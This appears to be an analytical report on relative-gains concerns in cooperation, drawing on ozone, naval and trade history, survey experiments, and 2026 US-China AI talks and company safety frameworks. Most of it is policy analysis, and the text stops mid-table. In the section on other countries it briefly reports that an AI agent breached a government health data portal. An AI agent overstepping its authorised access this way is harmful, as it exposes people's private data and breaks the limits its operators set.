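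The money came from a fund that the parties created in 1990. The fund was a side payment of the kind Snidal had proposed. It cost the donors less than it seemed to because, as DeSombre notes, much of the money was spent on equipment, chemicals and expertise from companies in developed countries. India and China stayed out at first, which left chemical companies a market there, as EPA (2017) describes for one solvent. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

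The fund probably helped to bring them in, but staying out was also becoming more expensive. *Article 4* of the treaty, as published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, required parties to stop importing controlled substances from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force, with bans on products containing those substances to follow. From 1993, developing countries inside the treaty could no longer export the substances to countries outside it. A non-party could be exempted from the import bans if the parties found that it was following the same rules and it had submitted its data. These measures penalised free riding more than non-membership, and Barrett credits them with preventing free riding. Because the fund and the trade measures operated at the same time, the history does not show how much each contributed.

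The WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* explains that governments reported production of the chemicals and required licences for trade in them. But compliance was far from perfect. Customs officers had trouble telling new CFCs from recycled ones, which remained legal. DeSombre cites industry estimates that up to 20% of the CFCs in use in the mid-1990s may have come from the black market. The ten-year delay made smuggling easier by keeping production legal in some countries after others had stopped.

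The treaty could survive this smuggling because the damage from each violation was small and gradual. Smuggling slowed the ozone layer's recovery, but no country could use illegal refrigerant to overpower another. DeSombre expected demand to fall as people replaced their old car air conditioners. Substitutes also explain much of the treaty's success. Many cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, but taxes on CFCs narrowed the difference, and companies that had once resisted regulation could profit from replacing their own products.

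### Rivals that kept trading

If governments generally put much weight on a dangerous rival's gains, we would expect them to restrict trade with that rival well before a war. *Trading with the Enemy* (Liberman, 1996) examines Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second, and concludes that relative economic gains are not very important when there are several great powers. One reason is that alliances can shift, so a state that gives up trade with one rival may not become safer. Cutting off trade can also make a rival more hostile.

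Liberman argued that earlier studies had exaggerated the importance of relative gains because they failed to distinguish policies meant to protect a country from policies meant to enrich it. This criticism applies directly to the disputes over Japanese industry. His own cases have a different weakness. Both pairs of countries kept trading but eventually fought, so the cases show how governments behaved, not that their rivals' gains were harmless. The United States did cut off Japan's oil in 1941, but in response to Japanese expansion, not to an unequal trade deal.

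Statistical studies have mixed results. *Sleeping with the Enemy* examines seven pairs of states since 1870 and compares their trade trends before and after war began. In most cases war had no significant effect, although it sometimes reduced trade temporarily. This fits poorly with the view that states cut trade to deny gains to an enemy, but a test with only seven pairs can easily miss a moderate effect.

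Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield, in *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993), found more support for the realists. They reasoned that gains from trade free resources for military use, so a government should prefer to trade with allies. In data on major powers from 1905 onwards, allies did trade more with each other, and the effect was stronger when two great powers dominated the world than when there were several. This fits both Snidal's argument about numbers and Liberman's about multipolarity.

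*Trade in War* suggests why the two kinds of result may be compatible. It argues that governments at war decide product by product, banning a product only when the enemy can quickly turn it into military strength and the ban would lose them little revenue. Total trade could therefore hold up even while governments withheld the goods they considered most dangerous.

### How frontier training compares

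| Case | Main parties | How they divided the gain | Visibility of compliance | Military value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokyo Round codes | The United States and the European Community, among others | Coverage of each code | Mixed | Low |
| Japanese industry | Two | Production shares, restricted know-how, open bidding | High for contracts, low for later use of know-how | High for the fighter |
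| Washington treaty | Five | Tonnage ratios and frozen bases | High for battleships, lower for displacement | High |
| Montreal Protocol | Two in the main bargain, 170 in all by September 1999 | Percentage cuts, delays and aid | Mixed | Very low |

Rules for frontier training, like the Tokyo Round codes, are hard to write because they must fit different domestic systems. A duty to report incidents or admit auditors could cost an American company and a Chinese one very different amounts, and neither government could calculate the difference in advance. Trade negotiators could usually correct a bad bargain later, but a government that expects a decisive lead would be less confident that it could renegotiate.

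The FS-X case resembles frontier training because the follower could catch up by learning from the leader, and what it learned had both civilian and military uses. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would fall six or seven months further behind without American models to follow, which would be the same kind of dependence. But unlike China, Japan relied on American protection, so it had good reason to accept revised terms.

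Of these cases, the naval treaty most closely resembles AI in the number of parties and their military rivalry. Negotiators could also express compute limits as a ratio, as they did with tonnage. Japan's acceptance of 60% shows that a follower can agree to stay behind if other terms make the gap less dangerous. The freeze on bases did this for Japan, but the treaty does not suggest an equivalent for AI. The time available to respond also differs, since a battleship took about three years to build, while in Gan's example the follower needs only 12 months to overtake a paused leader. Developers facing a limit on one kind of training could also move their effort to a kind that the rule left out, as navies did with cruisers.

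Frontier AI training resembles the Montreal Protocol case in that the danger is shared and the benefits of an agreement reach outsiders. Another possible similarity is that a leading company favours a rule because it expects to cope with it best. But CFC producers could sell a safer product that did much the same job, while frontier developers have no comparable substitute for a more capable model. The ozone treaty could also withstand years of smuggling, whereas a single successful breakout might end an AI agreement.

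None of the four cases involved a technology that both endangered everyone and could settle a military rivalry. The Montreal Protocol restricted chemicals that endangered everyone but had almost no strategic value. The Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships, which had great strategic value but did not threaten the countries that built them.

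## Experiments, surveys and simulation games

In the historical cases, governments that objected to a partner's gains usually had some other reason to object as well, which makes it hard to tell how much the gains mattered. An experimenter can remove much of this ambiguity by writing versions of a deal that differ only in what the other country gets, then randomly assigning each respondent to read one. If support differs between the versions, the cause must be the partner's gain or something that respondents infer from it. Several experiments have taken roughly this approach, but they asked ordinary Americans about trade policy, which is very different from a cabinet deciding on frontier AI.

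### The same deal with different partners

In *Motivations for Choice*, Rousseau (2002) asked undergraduates at four American universities and, separately, members of the public in Virginia whether they would support a trade deal from which the United States would gain a little and its partner a lot. The partner was Russia, China, Japan or Canada, assigned at random. People were more likely to support the deal if the partner was Russia or Canada than if it was China or Japan. Yeung and Quek (2022) reproduce Rousseau's question in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*.

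This could be evidence about the weights w, with Americans caring more about the gains of China and Japan. Economic rivalry seems to explain the order of the countries better than military danger does. Japan was an American ally, so respondents who feared an attack should have objected more to Russia's gains than to Japan's.

Everyone in the experiment heard about an agreement that favoured the other side, so, as Yeung and Quek point out, it measures the effect of the partner's identity and not the effect of the gap in gains. Someone who disliked any trade with China would have given the same answer as someone who worried about China's larger gain.

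Rousseau also found that many people don't compare gains the way realists assume. Some applied a standard such as equity, while others used a mixed strategy, looking at relative gains when they could win something and at absolute gains when they could lose something. If that carries over to AI, people might care less about who comes out ahead when a safety standard is presented as a way to avoid a catastrophe than as a source of benefits.

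### Whether people want the partner to lose

In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, Mutz and Kim (2017) varied how a trade policy affected jobs in the United States and an unnamed partner country. They measured the general attitudes of a nationally representative American panel in October 2013, then described a specific trade policy to 2,350 of the same people in December. In one version the United States gained jobs and the partner lost them, in another the reverse happened, and in the third both gained.

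Respondents cared a great deal about American jobs. Support on a four-point scale was 69% higher when the United States gained. Only 22% favoured a policy that eliminated one American job and created 1,000 abroad. Most respondents therefore refused a large joint gain, but we can't infer k from this, since a person with a k of zero who counts only American jobs would refuse too.

The relevant comparison for k is between the two versions in which the United States gained jobs. Average support was 2.78 in one and 2.74 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.64). If each country gains or loses the same number of jobs, g, then under Grieco's formula the deal is worth g to a respondent when both countries gain, and g + 2kg when the partner loses. Support averaged roughly 1.6 when the United States lost jobs. If support rises in proportion to the value of the deal, these averages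 imply that k is within about 0.04 of zero.

That average combines two groups with opposite preferences. Mutz and Kim had measured social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy over equality between groups. People below the median liked the policy better when the partner also gained, while people above it liked the policy better when the partner lost. The half of the sample who had earlier said that trade helps one country and hurts the other also preferred the partner to lose. With social dominance held constant, people with this zero-sum view of trade had about 44% lower odds of stronger support for the mutually beneficial version, relative to the other. Mutz and Kim did not assign these views at random, so something else about the people who hold them may explain part of the difference.

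Mutz and Kim illustrate the extreme case with an Eastern European folk tale. God offers the peasant Vladimir any wish, but his neighbour Ivan will get twice as much, and Vladimir asks to lose an eye. In Grieco's terms, Vladimir gets −1 and Ivan gets −2, so the wish is worth −1 + k to Vladimir, which is positive only if k is above 1. With such a k, he would also turn down every wish that benefits him, because Ivan's lead would matter more to him than his own gain. Psychologists have found that some people do choose this way, although Mutz and Kim don't expect most people to.

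Respondents also thought the United States gained significantly more jobs when the partner lost jobs than when the partner gained them, although the American gain was the same. Someone who made this mistake would appear to have a positive k even if they cared only about American jobs. The mistake may be common outside the experiment too. Only 11% of the sample believed that trade created jobs on both sides, and 50% thought it helped the partner and hurt the United States.

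### When the partner gains more

Mutz and Kim compared versions in which the partner either gained about as much as the United States or lost. Their experiment therefore tests whether Americans like being ahead, but not whether they would reject a deal that put them behind. Yeung and Quek tested the second possibility in August 2018, during the US-China trade war, with 1,733 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

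Half the respondents read about a proposal to remove import limits, which would benefit the citizens of both countries. The other half read about a proposal to impose limits, which would benefit Americans and hurt the partner's citizens. The partner was either China or an unnamed "Country X". Within each of these four groups, a random half also learned that the effect on the partner's citizens would be significantly greater than the gain to Americans. Everyone then rated the policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly favour).

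| Policy and partner | Without the extra information | With it | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both gain, China | 4.40 | 3.69 | −0.71 |
| Both gain, Country X | 4.89 | 4.59 | −0.29 |
| Partner loses, China | 3.39 | 2.82 | −0.57 |
| Partner loses, Country X | 3.38 | 2.58 | −0.80 |

When both countries gained, respondents liked the policy less if China gained more. Their average rating was 0.71 lower, about a third of a standard deviation, and the share who supported the policy fell by 10.7 percentage points. The average rating among those who knew that China would gain more was 3.69, which is still on the favourable side of the scale's midpoint.

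The smaller drop for Country X could be chance (p = 0.08), but an experiment with about 200 people per group has only about a 40% chance of detecting a true effect of that size. The drop was 0.42 points larger for China, but that difference could also be chance (p of about 0.10, calculated from the published standard errors), and testing it properly would take roughly three times as many respondents. Merely naming China also lowered support by 0.49 points before anyone mentioned unequal gains, which supports the criticism of Rousseau's design.

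The effect may be larger than the table shows. Yeung and Quek did not tell the comparison group that the gains were equal, because that might have made people think about fairness. But if half of Americans already believe that trade mostly helps the other country, as Mutz and Kim found in 2013, some people in the comparison group probably assumed that China would gain more.

The two rows in which the partner loses are harder to reconcile with Grieco's formula. A larger loss for the partner puts the United States further ahead, so anyone with a positive k should support the policy more. Support fell instead, even when the partner was China. Yeung and Quek attribute this to concern for other people. They suspect that the same concern hid a relative-gains effect in Mutz and Kim's experiment, where the partner's job losses gave the United States an advantage but also harmed foreigners. Respondents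 could have had more selfish reasons, such as fear of retaliation. Yeung and Quek asked people to explain their answers, sorted the replies by motive, with retaliation as a separate category, and conclude that the replies support their interpretation.

The four results look more like a dislike of being behind than a wish to be ahead. This distinction matters because, in the two-party models, k could turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma only if the parties also enjoyed being ahead. But neither experiment includes a deal from which both countries gain and the United States gains more, which would settle the question. Someone who is reluctant to hurt foreigners may not mind gaining more than they do.

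No one can calculate k from these results either, because the respondents never learned how much more the partner would gain. A better design would hold the American gain V fixed and raise the partner's gain W until the respondent refused. At that point k equals V/(W − V). A respondent who accepts a deal when the partner gains twice as much as the United States, but refuses when it gains three times as much, has a k between 1/2 and 1.

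### Fairness and fear

People may object to a rival's larger gain because they think it is unfair, even if they don't fear what the rival will do with it. Brutger and Rathbun (2021), in *Fair Share?*, examined two standards of fairness in American attitudes to trade: equality, where both sides gain the same, and equity, where each side's gain reflects what it put in. They also asked whether the public applies these standards impartially, and found evidence for what they call "asymmetric fairness".

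The two standards can require very different payments. In the earlier example, a safety rule gives each party a benefit of 10 and costs them 6 and 2, so they gain 4 and 8. To equalise the gains, the second party must transfer 2 to the first. To make the gains proportional to the costs, it must transfer 5, because the first party is then due 9 of the total gain of 12. If each party sincerely believes that the standard favouring it is fair, they may fail to agree even though neither fears the other.

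A single refusal because the terms seem unfair looks exactly like one caused by a positive k, but it calls for a different remedy. Brutger and Rathbun, quoted by Yeung and Quek, connect relative-gains concerns with the possibility that the other side will use its gains for coercion. Making the gap harmless should reassure a government with that fear, but one that thinks the terms are unfair would still want different terms. The second government might accept a smaller gain if persuaded that the other side had contributed more.

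Lobo and Brutger (2025), in *Fairness According to Whom?*, used the same data to study how white and Black Americans differ in their perceptions of fairness and how this affects their attitudes to trade. ProMarket's *How Race Shapes Americans' Views of Fairness and Trade* (2026) puts the re-analysis sample at 2,674 respondents and attributes the difference partly to the two groups living in separate communities. If views of fair trade vary this way within one country, American and Chinese negotiators may not mean the same thing by a fair limit on compute.

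### From citizens to governments and companies

Survey respondents lose nothing by refusing a hypothetical deal, and most know little about its consequences, whereas a cabinet has intelligence reports and expert advice and is responsible for the result. The public's views matter mainly if a government needs votes to ratify an agreement or expects opponents to campaign against it. Opponents would presumably repeat that China gains more, while supporters would stress the danger that both countries avoid. Yeung and Quek's respondents read one short message and no rebuttal, so the experiment can't show which side would prevail.

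The studies suggest who would be hardest to persuade. In Yeung and Quek's experiment, unequal gains affected nationalists especially strongly when the partner was China, and hawks and Republicans showed a similar pattern. Mutz and Kim found that Republicans were more supportive than Democrats when the United States gained jobs and the partner lost them, but less supportive when both gained. An American government's sensitivity to relative gains might therefore depend partly on which party it has to satisfy.

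Educated officials may be no less prone to this than the public. In Mutz and Kim's sample, high social dominance was more common among poorly educated men, but the zero-sum view of trade was more common among people who were older, better educated and richer. Senior officials are likely to be all three. They may have learned to think differently about policy, but we can't tell from a survey of the public whether they have.

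If Lipson was right about security relationships, the trade results understate how strongly people would react to an AI agreement with China. But an AI agreement could also protect both countries from a common catastrophe, which a trade deal does not, and that benefit might outweigh the concern about relative gains. Mutz and Kim varied the number of jobs at stake and found that support rose only slightly with the total, but responses to extra jobs are a poor guide to how people would value protection from a disaster.

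The evidence applies even less directly to companies, because a citizen judging what is good for the United States is in a different position from a director who answers to shareholders. k should be easier to measure for managers than for voters, because profit is a common unit. An experimenter could let managers choose between a higher profit for their own company and a lower one that leaves it further ahead of a competitor, and pay them according to their own company's profit. Refusing the higher profit would then cost them money, which makes it stronger evidence than an answer on a seven-point scale. But a manager who sacrifices profit now may expect to win customers later, so the experimenter would have to rule out future gains before attributing the choice to k.

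### Asking about AI and playing it out

A survey could ask whether people would support slowing frontier AI training if China did the same, and whether they would if China did not. Absolute gains alone could produce a large difference between the answers, though it would be easy to misread as a relative-gains concern. Suppose the United States loses 6 by slowing, and gains 10 in safety if China joins but 5 if China stays out. Someone with a k of zero, who does not care how China fares, values the joint slowdown at 4 and the unilateral one at −1. This person supports slowing only if China does too, because the safety gain from slowing alone is smaller than the loss.

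To isolate k, the survey needs three versions in which both countries comply and only the division of the gains changes. A fourth, in which the United States acts alone, is useful for comparison:

- Both countries slow down and bear the same cost.
- Both slow down, and China bears a smaller cost.
- Both slow down, and the United States bears a smaller cost.
- Only the United States slows down.

If support fell from the first version to the second, that would indicate that respondents dislike being behind. If it rose from the first to the third, that would indicate that they enjoy being ahead, provided that only China's cost changes. The difference in support between the first and last versions would reflect relative-gains concerns, but also the lower safety benefit and resentment of free riders. The wording should state that inspectors can verify compliance. Otherwise, respondents who expect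 China to cheat will answer as if they had read the last version. Asking people in China the same questions, with the countries swapped, would show whether they fear a frozen gap as much as Americans fear a shrinking one.

Simulation games can capture how rival governments or AI companies might respond to each other's moves, which a survey leaves out. Players take these roles over several rounds and act on incomplete information. An observer can see whether cooperation came after an accident, a private conversation or an offer of inspections. Such sequences can suggest causes that nobody had thought to put in a questionnaire, but they don't establish those causes unless the organisers vary the event at random between games.

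A game's rules also need scrutiny because they can create the concern under study. If the organisers declare one winner, a player has no use for a gain that benefits a rival more, and the game in effect assigns everyone a very high k. If players instead score points for their own country's outcome, and all lose in a catastrophe, the same people may cooperate readily. To learn about relative gains, researchers would run both scoring systems with similar groups and compare how often they reach an agreement.

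The number of games limits the precision of the results, because players at the same table influence each other. Forty games with six players each provide 40 independent outcomes rather than 240. If half of those games ended in cooperation, the true rate under the same rules could plausibly be from about 35% to 65%. Players also risk neither their country's security nor their company's survival, so even a precise figure would describe how people play under those rules, and only loosely how a cabinet or a board would decide.

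## How governments have negotiated over frontier AI

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in 2026 with their countries' security at stake. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. By late November, their governments had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. According to the American side, the two leaders had also agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions. They had not announced a common rule on frontier training.

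### The three summits

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva talks did not continue under the next US administration.

The US and Chinese governments gave different accounts of their May 2026 summit in Beijing. China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists agreements on aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths, but nothing on AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that Beijing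 gave no time frame for the dialogue. The White House may have omitted the dialogue because it considered the talks unimportant, or because it did not want to advertise AI talks with a rival.

By September both governments were willing to put their AI dialogue in writing. Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set it up during trade talks on 20–23 September. They also held a first session then, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Some news reports describe the November talks as the first, but the White House called them the "next exchange", which fits the Chinese account.

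ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' September texts, which are nearly identical. Both provide for a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence (SI)" where China's State Council wrote "AI", and it promised the next exchange "by" November rather than "in" November. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

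Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, whereas researchers usually reserve the term for systems far more capable than people. An American "SI incident" therefore need not involve an especially powerful system. Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), argues for sharing terms for risk without sharing technology. Shared terms should be among the easier things for rivals to agree on, since a common definition burdens both sides about equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Judging by the September texts, though, reaching agreement may still take some work.

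The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November lasted about an hour. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the Chinese account, which called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC about the military understanding. It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met again before the end of November.

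### What they agreed

| Subject | Position by late November | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue on AI | Agreed, with a first session in September | Both governments' texts; China's Commerce Ministry for the session |
| Incident channel | Agreed, but without published triggers or procedures | Both governments' texts |
| Humans in major military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | His interview |
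| Exchange of testing practices | Expected | Bessent's speech before the summit |
| Common rule on frontier training | None announced | |

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The claim is unconfirmed, since BigGo Finance is a finance aggregator and the phrase does not appear in the accounts from The Straits Times or the American government broadcaster VOA.

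The military understanding is also less well documented than the headlines implied. Neither government included it in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both Bessent's version and Xinhua's, in which Xi called for the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi's statement is broader than Bessent's and does not specifically mention military decisions.

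In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent first applies the commitment to "any military decisions" and later only to a "major military operation". Even the narrower version would go beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the commitment will work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can make decisions faster than its adversaries. If speed wins battles, each side will be tempted to remove humans from military decisions in a war, whatever the other does. The commitment would then face a prisoner's dilemma with no monitoring.

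The incident channel still lacks a definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear what would trigger its use or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree on a threshold for notifying each other, perhaps with dedicated technical staff. By November, The Straits Times was describing a mechanism that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore", which sounds less settled than the September texts.

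Even a warning system can produce unequal gains. Suppose American developers have three reportable incidents for every Chinese one, because they train more of the most capable models. Each warning gives the country that receives it a safety benefit of 5 and the sender a loss of 1 from exposed secrets. The United States then gains 5 − 3 = 2 and China gains 15 − 1 = 14. Under Grieco's formula, Washington would refuse at any k above one sixth. Bessent nevertheless made the channel a priority in the talks before the September summit. He may not have expected the warnings to reveal much, or the reporting threshold may end up so high that neither side sends many. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

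Bessent also wanted to discuss uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. These are probably the easiest dangers for rivals to discuss, because neither government benefits when a terrorist group obtains such a weapon.

### How much relative position mattered

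On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Trump administration announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips through overseas data centres. The United States already restricted direct sales of these chips to China. China warned the next day that it would take countermeasures if the United States went ahead.

Grieco's formula is one way to interpret such a measure. Suppose a restriction costs the United States 1 in lost sales and denies China a gain of 3. A government would impose it if its k were above one half, but not if its k were zero. Nobody has published reliable values for either loss, and the American one may be small. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy under licence. Restricting a product that a rival hardly buys sacrifices little, so the limits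 on direct sales are weak evidence of a high k. Chinese demand for rented chips abroad may be stronger.

Washington also justifies the controls by arguing that the chips could strengthen China's military. A state in Powell's model would impose such controls because it feared an attack, even if it did not mind second place for its own sake. Bessent similarly defended the American lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. Asia Society describes a Commerce Department order that barred foreign nationals in general, not just Chinese nationals, from using Anthropic's model Fable 5 because adversaries and non-state actors might bypass its safeguards.

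Chip controls could still make a training agreement harder to reach, because they change what each side expects to happen without one. Suppose a joint limit would be worth 4 to the United States and would freeze the gap between the two countries. If the gap would have stayed the same anyway, China also gains 4, and Washington signs at any k. But if the controls would have put the United States another 3 ahead, freezing the gap gives China a gain of 7, and Washington refuses once k exceeds 4/3. The same controls give Beijing more reason to sign, but Washington may see little need for an agreement that slows both countries if it can slow China by itself.

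Trump's own explanations are more direct evidence. Weeks before the September summit, he asked American companies not to slow down so that the country would stay ahead of China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Both reasons are explicitly about relative position. But Trump did not say whether he would also reject guardrails that bind both countries, which may not let China catch up the way guardrails on American companies alone would.

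At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation". His objection may not be about relative gains, since a global rule would bind China as well. If Washington feared only that countries outside a rule would get ahead, it should prefer a rule with as many members as possible. A country that leads in AI may reject every global rule because of relative gains, if it thinks the rules would fall hardest on itself. It may also reject them for reasons unrelated to relative gains, such as expecting others to ignore the rules or believing that regulation does more harm than good.

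Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", meaning that the two countries could agree on it and keep competing. The remark fits the relative-gains account well, because nothing the two governments have agreed to affects their chips or training runs. Their trade agreements follow a similar pattern, with a new Board of Trade that handles only "non-sensitive goods". But these were also the easiest commitments to make, and governments that had no interest in each other's gains and simply wanted something to announce might have chosen the same ones.

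Chinese officials object to unequal access and treatment. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) recounts that when Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies for allegedly copying the capabilities of American models, China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism". Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, advised both governments in September to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington imposed new restrictions in November, but the leaders still met, and the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that this was unsurprising, because Beijing wanted to emphasise the broader direction of the relationship. At least in public, Beijing did not make talks on AI safety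 conditional on access to chips, although it could still do so if the talks turned to limits on training.

Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said in remarks reported by VOA that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any cooperation. His explanation resembles Lieshout's view that states are most sensitive to gaps in gains when their capabilities are similar. A country that believes it can catch up also has a reason to refuse a freeze. However, no public account describes a joint training rule that one side offered and the other refused, so by Fearon's standard, the record shows that relative position matters in American AI policy, but not that it has blocked an agreement on training.

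### Other explanations

Doubt about the danger could produce the same result. If a government values a training rule's benefit at 3 and its cost at 4, and expects its rival to bear the same cost, it refuses whatever the value of k. Trump called the technology "almost completely good" at APEC but added that "we have to be careful". Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*. Xi sounded more cautious and called for human control.

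Both governments acknowledge some risks from AI. In June the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security, and in July Xi devoted one of the four parts of his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to safety. But most of the dangers officials name involve misuse and cyberattacks. Asia Society's analysts expect talks to begin with cybersecurity and biological misuse, and to reach loss of control and self-improving AI only in the most optimistic case. A rule on training would mainly address those last two risks. Doubt about them might therefore explain why the governments discuss incidents but not limits on training, though it does not explain the chip restrictions.

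Lack of verification is harder to assess as an obstacle. The two leaders reached the military understanding without any published monitoring arrangement, so they can evidently agree to something they cannot check. Complying with an unverified training limit is riskier than complying with that understanding, because a rival could use the time to get ahead. If lack of verification were the main obstacle, one would expect some discussion of inspections. There has been no public sign of any, but Fearon warned that states that expect cheating seldom open serious talks.

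Asia Society puts more emphasis on bureaucratic capacity. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who can test advanced models are not the ones with the power to make decisions. On the American side, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the most experience testing frontier models, but it cannot stop a release and its arrangements with companies are voluntary. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations. The June order asks developers for up to 30 days of voluntary access to certain models before release, and focuses on cyber capabilities. In China, several ministries and technical bodies share the work, and none has clear authority to judge the risks of frontier models.

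Xiao uses the same phrase but places the gap mainly between governments and the companies and universities that have the knowledge. In either version, a government may be unable to keep a promise its leader made sincerely. This explains the unfinished incident channel better than the other accounts do. It is a less convincing explanation for the missing training rule, because leaders can announce a goal before they have the staff to implement it, as they did with the channel. Bureaucratic weakness also doesn't explain the tightening of chip controls or the opposition to global regulation in principle.

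Domestic politics probably influenced the leaders' choice of subjects. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for APEC, told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips. Progress on farm trade could also help Trump in agricultural states after his party's losses in the midterm elections. Zhu feared that renewed anti-China sentiment in Washington would unsettle the relationship. There is also some domestic pressure to act on AI. The Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. If domestic politics is the main obstacle, a different Congress or president could change the American position quickly. A change of president can also end existing talks, as it did with the Geneva channel.

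These explanations are compatible. An official who thinks the danger is small will put more weight on losing the lead, and one whose agency cannot evaluate models will find it hard to judge either risk. Telling the explanations apart would require a specific joint offer whose terms negotiators could vary one at a time.

### Other countries and wider forums

Other governments have reason to worry that the two powers might strike a bargain without consulting them, as Liu (2026) warned in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* after the May summit. The planned incident channel connects only Washington and Beijing, but incidents can affect other countries. Australia, for example, has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. Countries outside the channel would benefit if it prevented a crisis, but they would have no right to a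 warning.

Leaving smaller countries out may have little effect on the relative-gains problem, since the US government seems most concerned about China. But smaller countries that supply chips or host data centres could help enforce a rule.

China formally prefers a wider forum. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun's answer when asked whether the bilateral dialogue would be sufficient for global AI governance. He said that China wanted the United Nations to be the "main channel" and called for a "fair and equitable" system. A country that is behind in AI might favour the United Nations out of principle, or because it expects more support there for its complaints about access to technology.

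China has also launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Xiao reports that some people in Washington see it as an answer to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chain for AI data centres. If each body attracts mainly one rival's partners, neither will reduce the two powers' concern about each other, and the two powers may compete over these bodies too. American restrictions could add to this division. Asia Society suggests that the order on Fable 5 may have pushed other countries to consider Chinese open models, which Washington cannot take away.

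The Group of 20 includes the United States, China and other large economies, so it could have been a forum for more than two parties. But the United States cut back its agenda and saw the December summit as a backdrop for another Trump-Xi meeting, according to people cited in Patrick (2026), *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*. As of early December, the summit was scheduled for 14 and 15 December in Doral, near Miami. Trump expected 14 or 15 leaders from countries outside the group to attend more or less without speaking, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*.

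## How AI companies have treated joint restraint

Several AI companies have published something close to a statement of what they would do if their rivals accepted limits on frontier training. These statements appear in the safety frameworks that set out when the companies would add safeguards or stop. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has published what it would do if the other accepted such limits.

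### Safeguards that depend on rivals

In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if development outran the company's ability to follow its safety procedures.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, replaced that pledge with promises that depend on competitors. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. An appendix gives the new promises:

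| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
| --- | --- |
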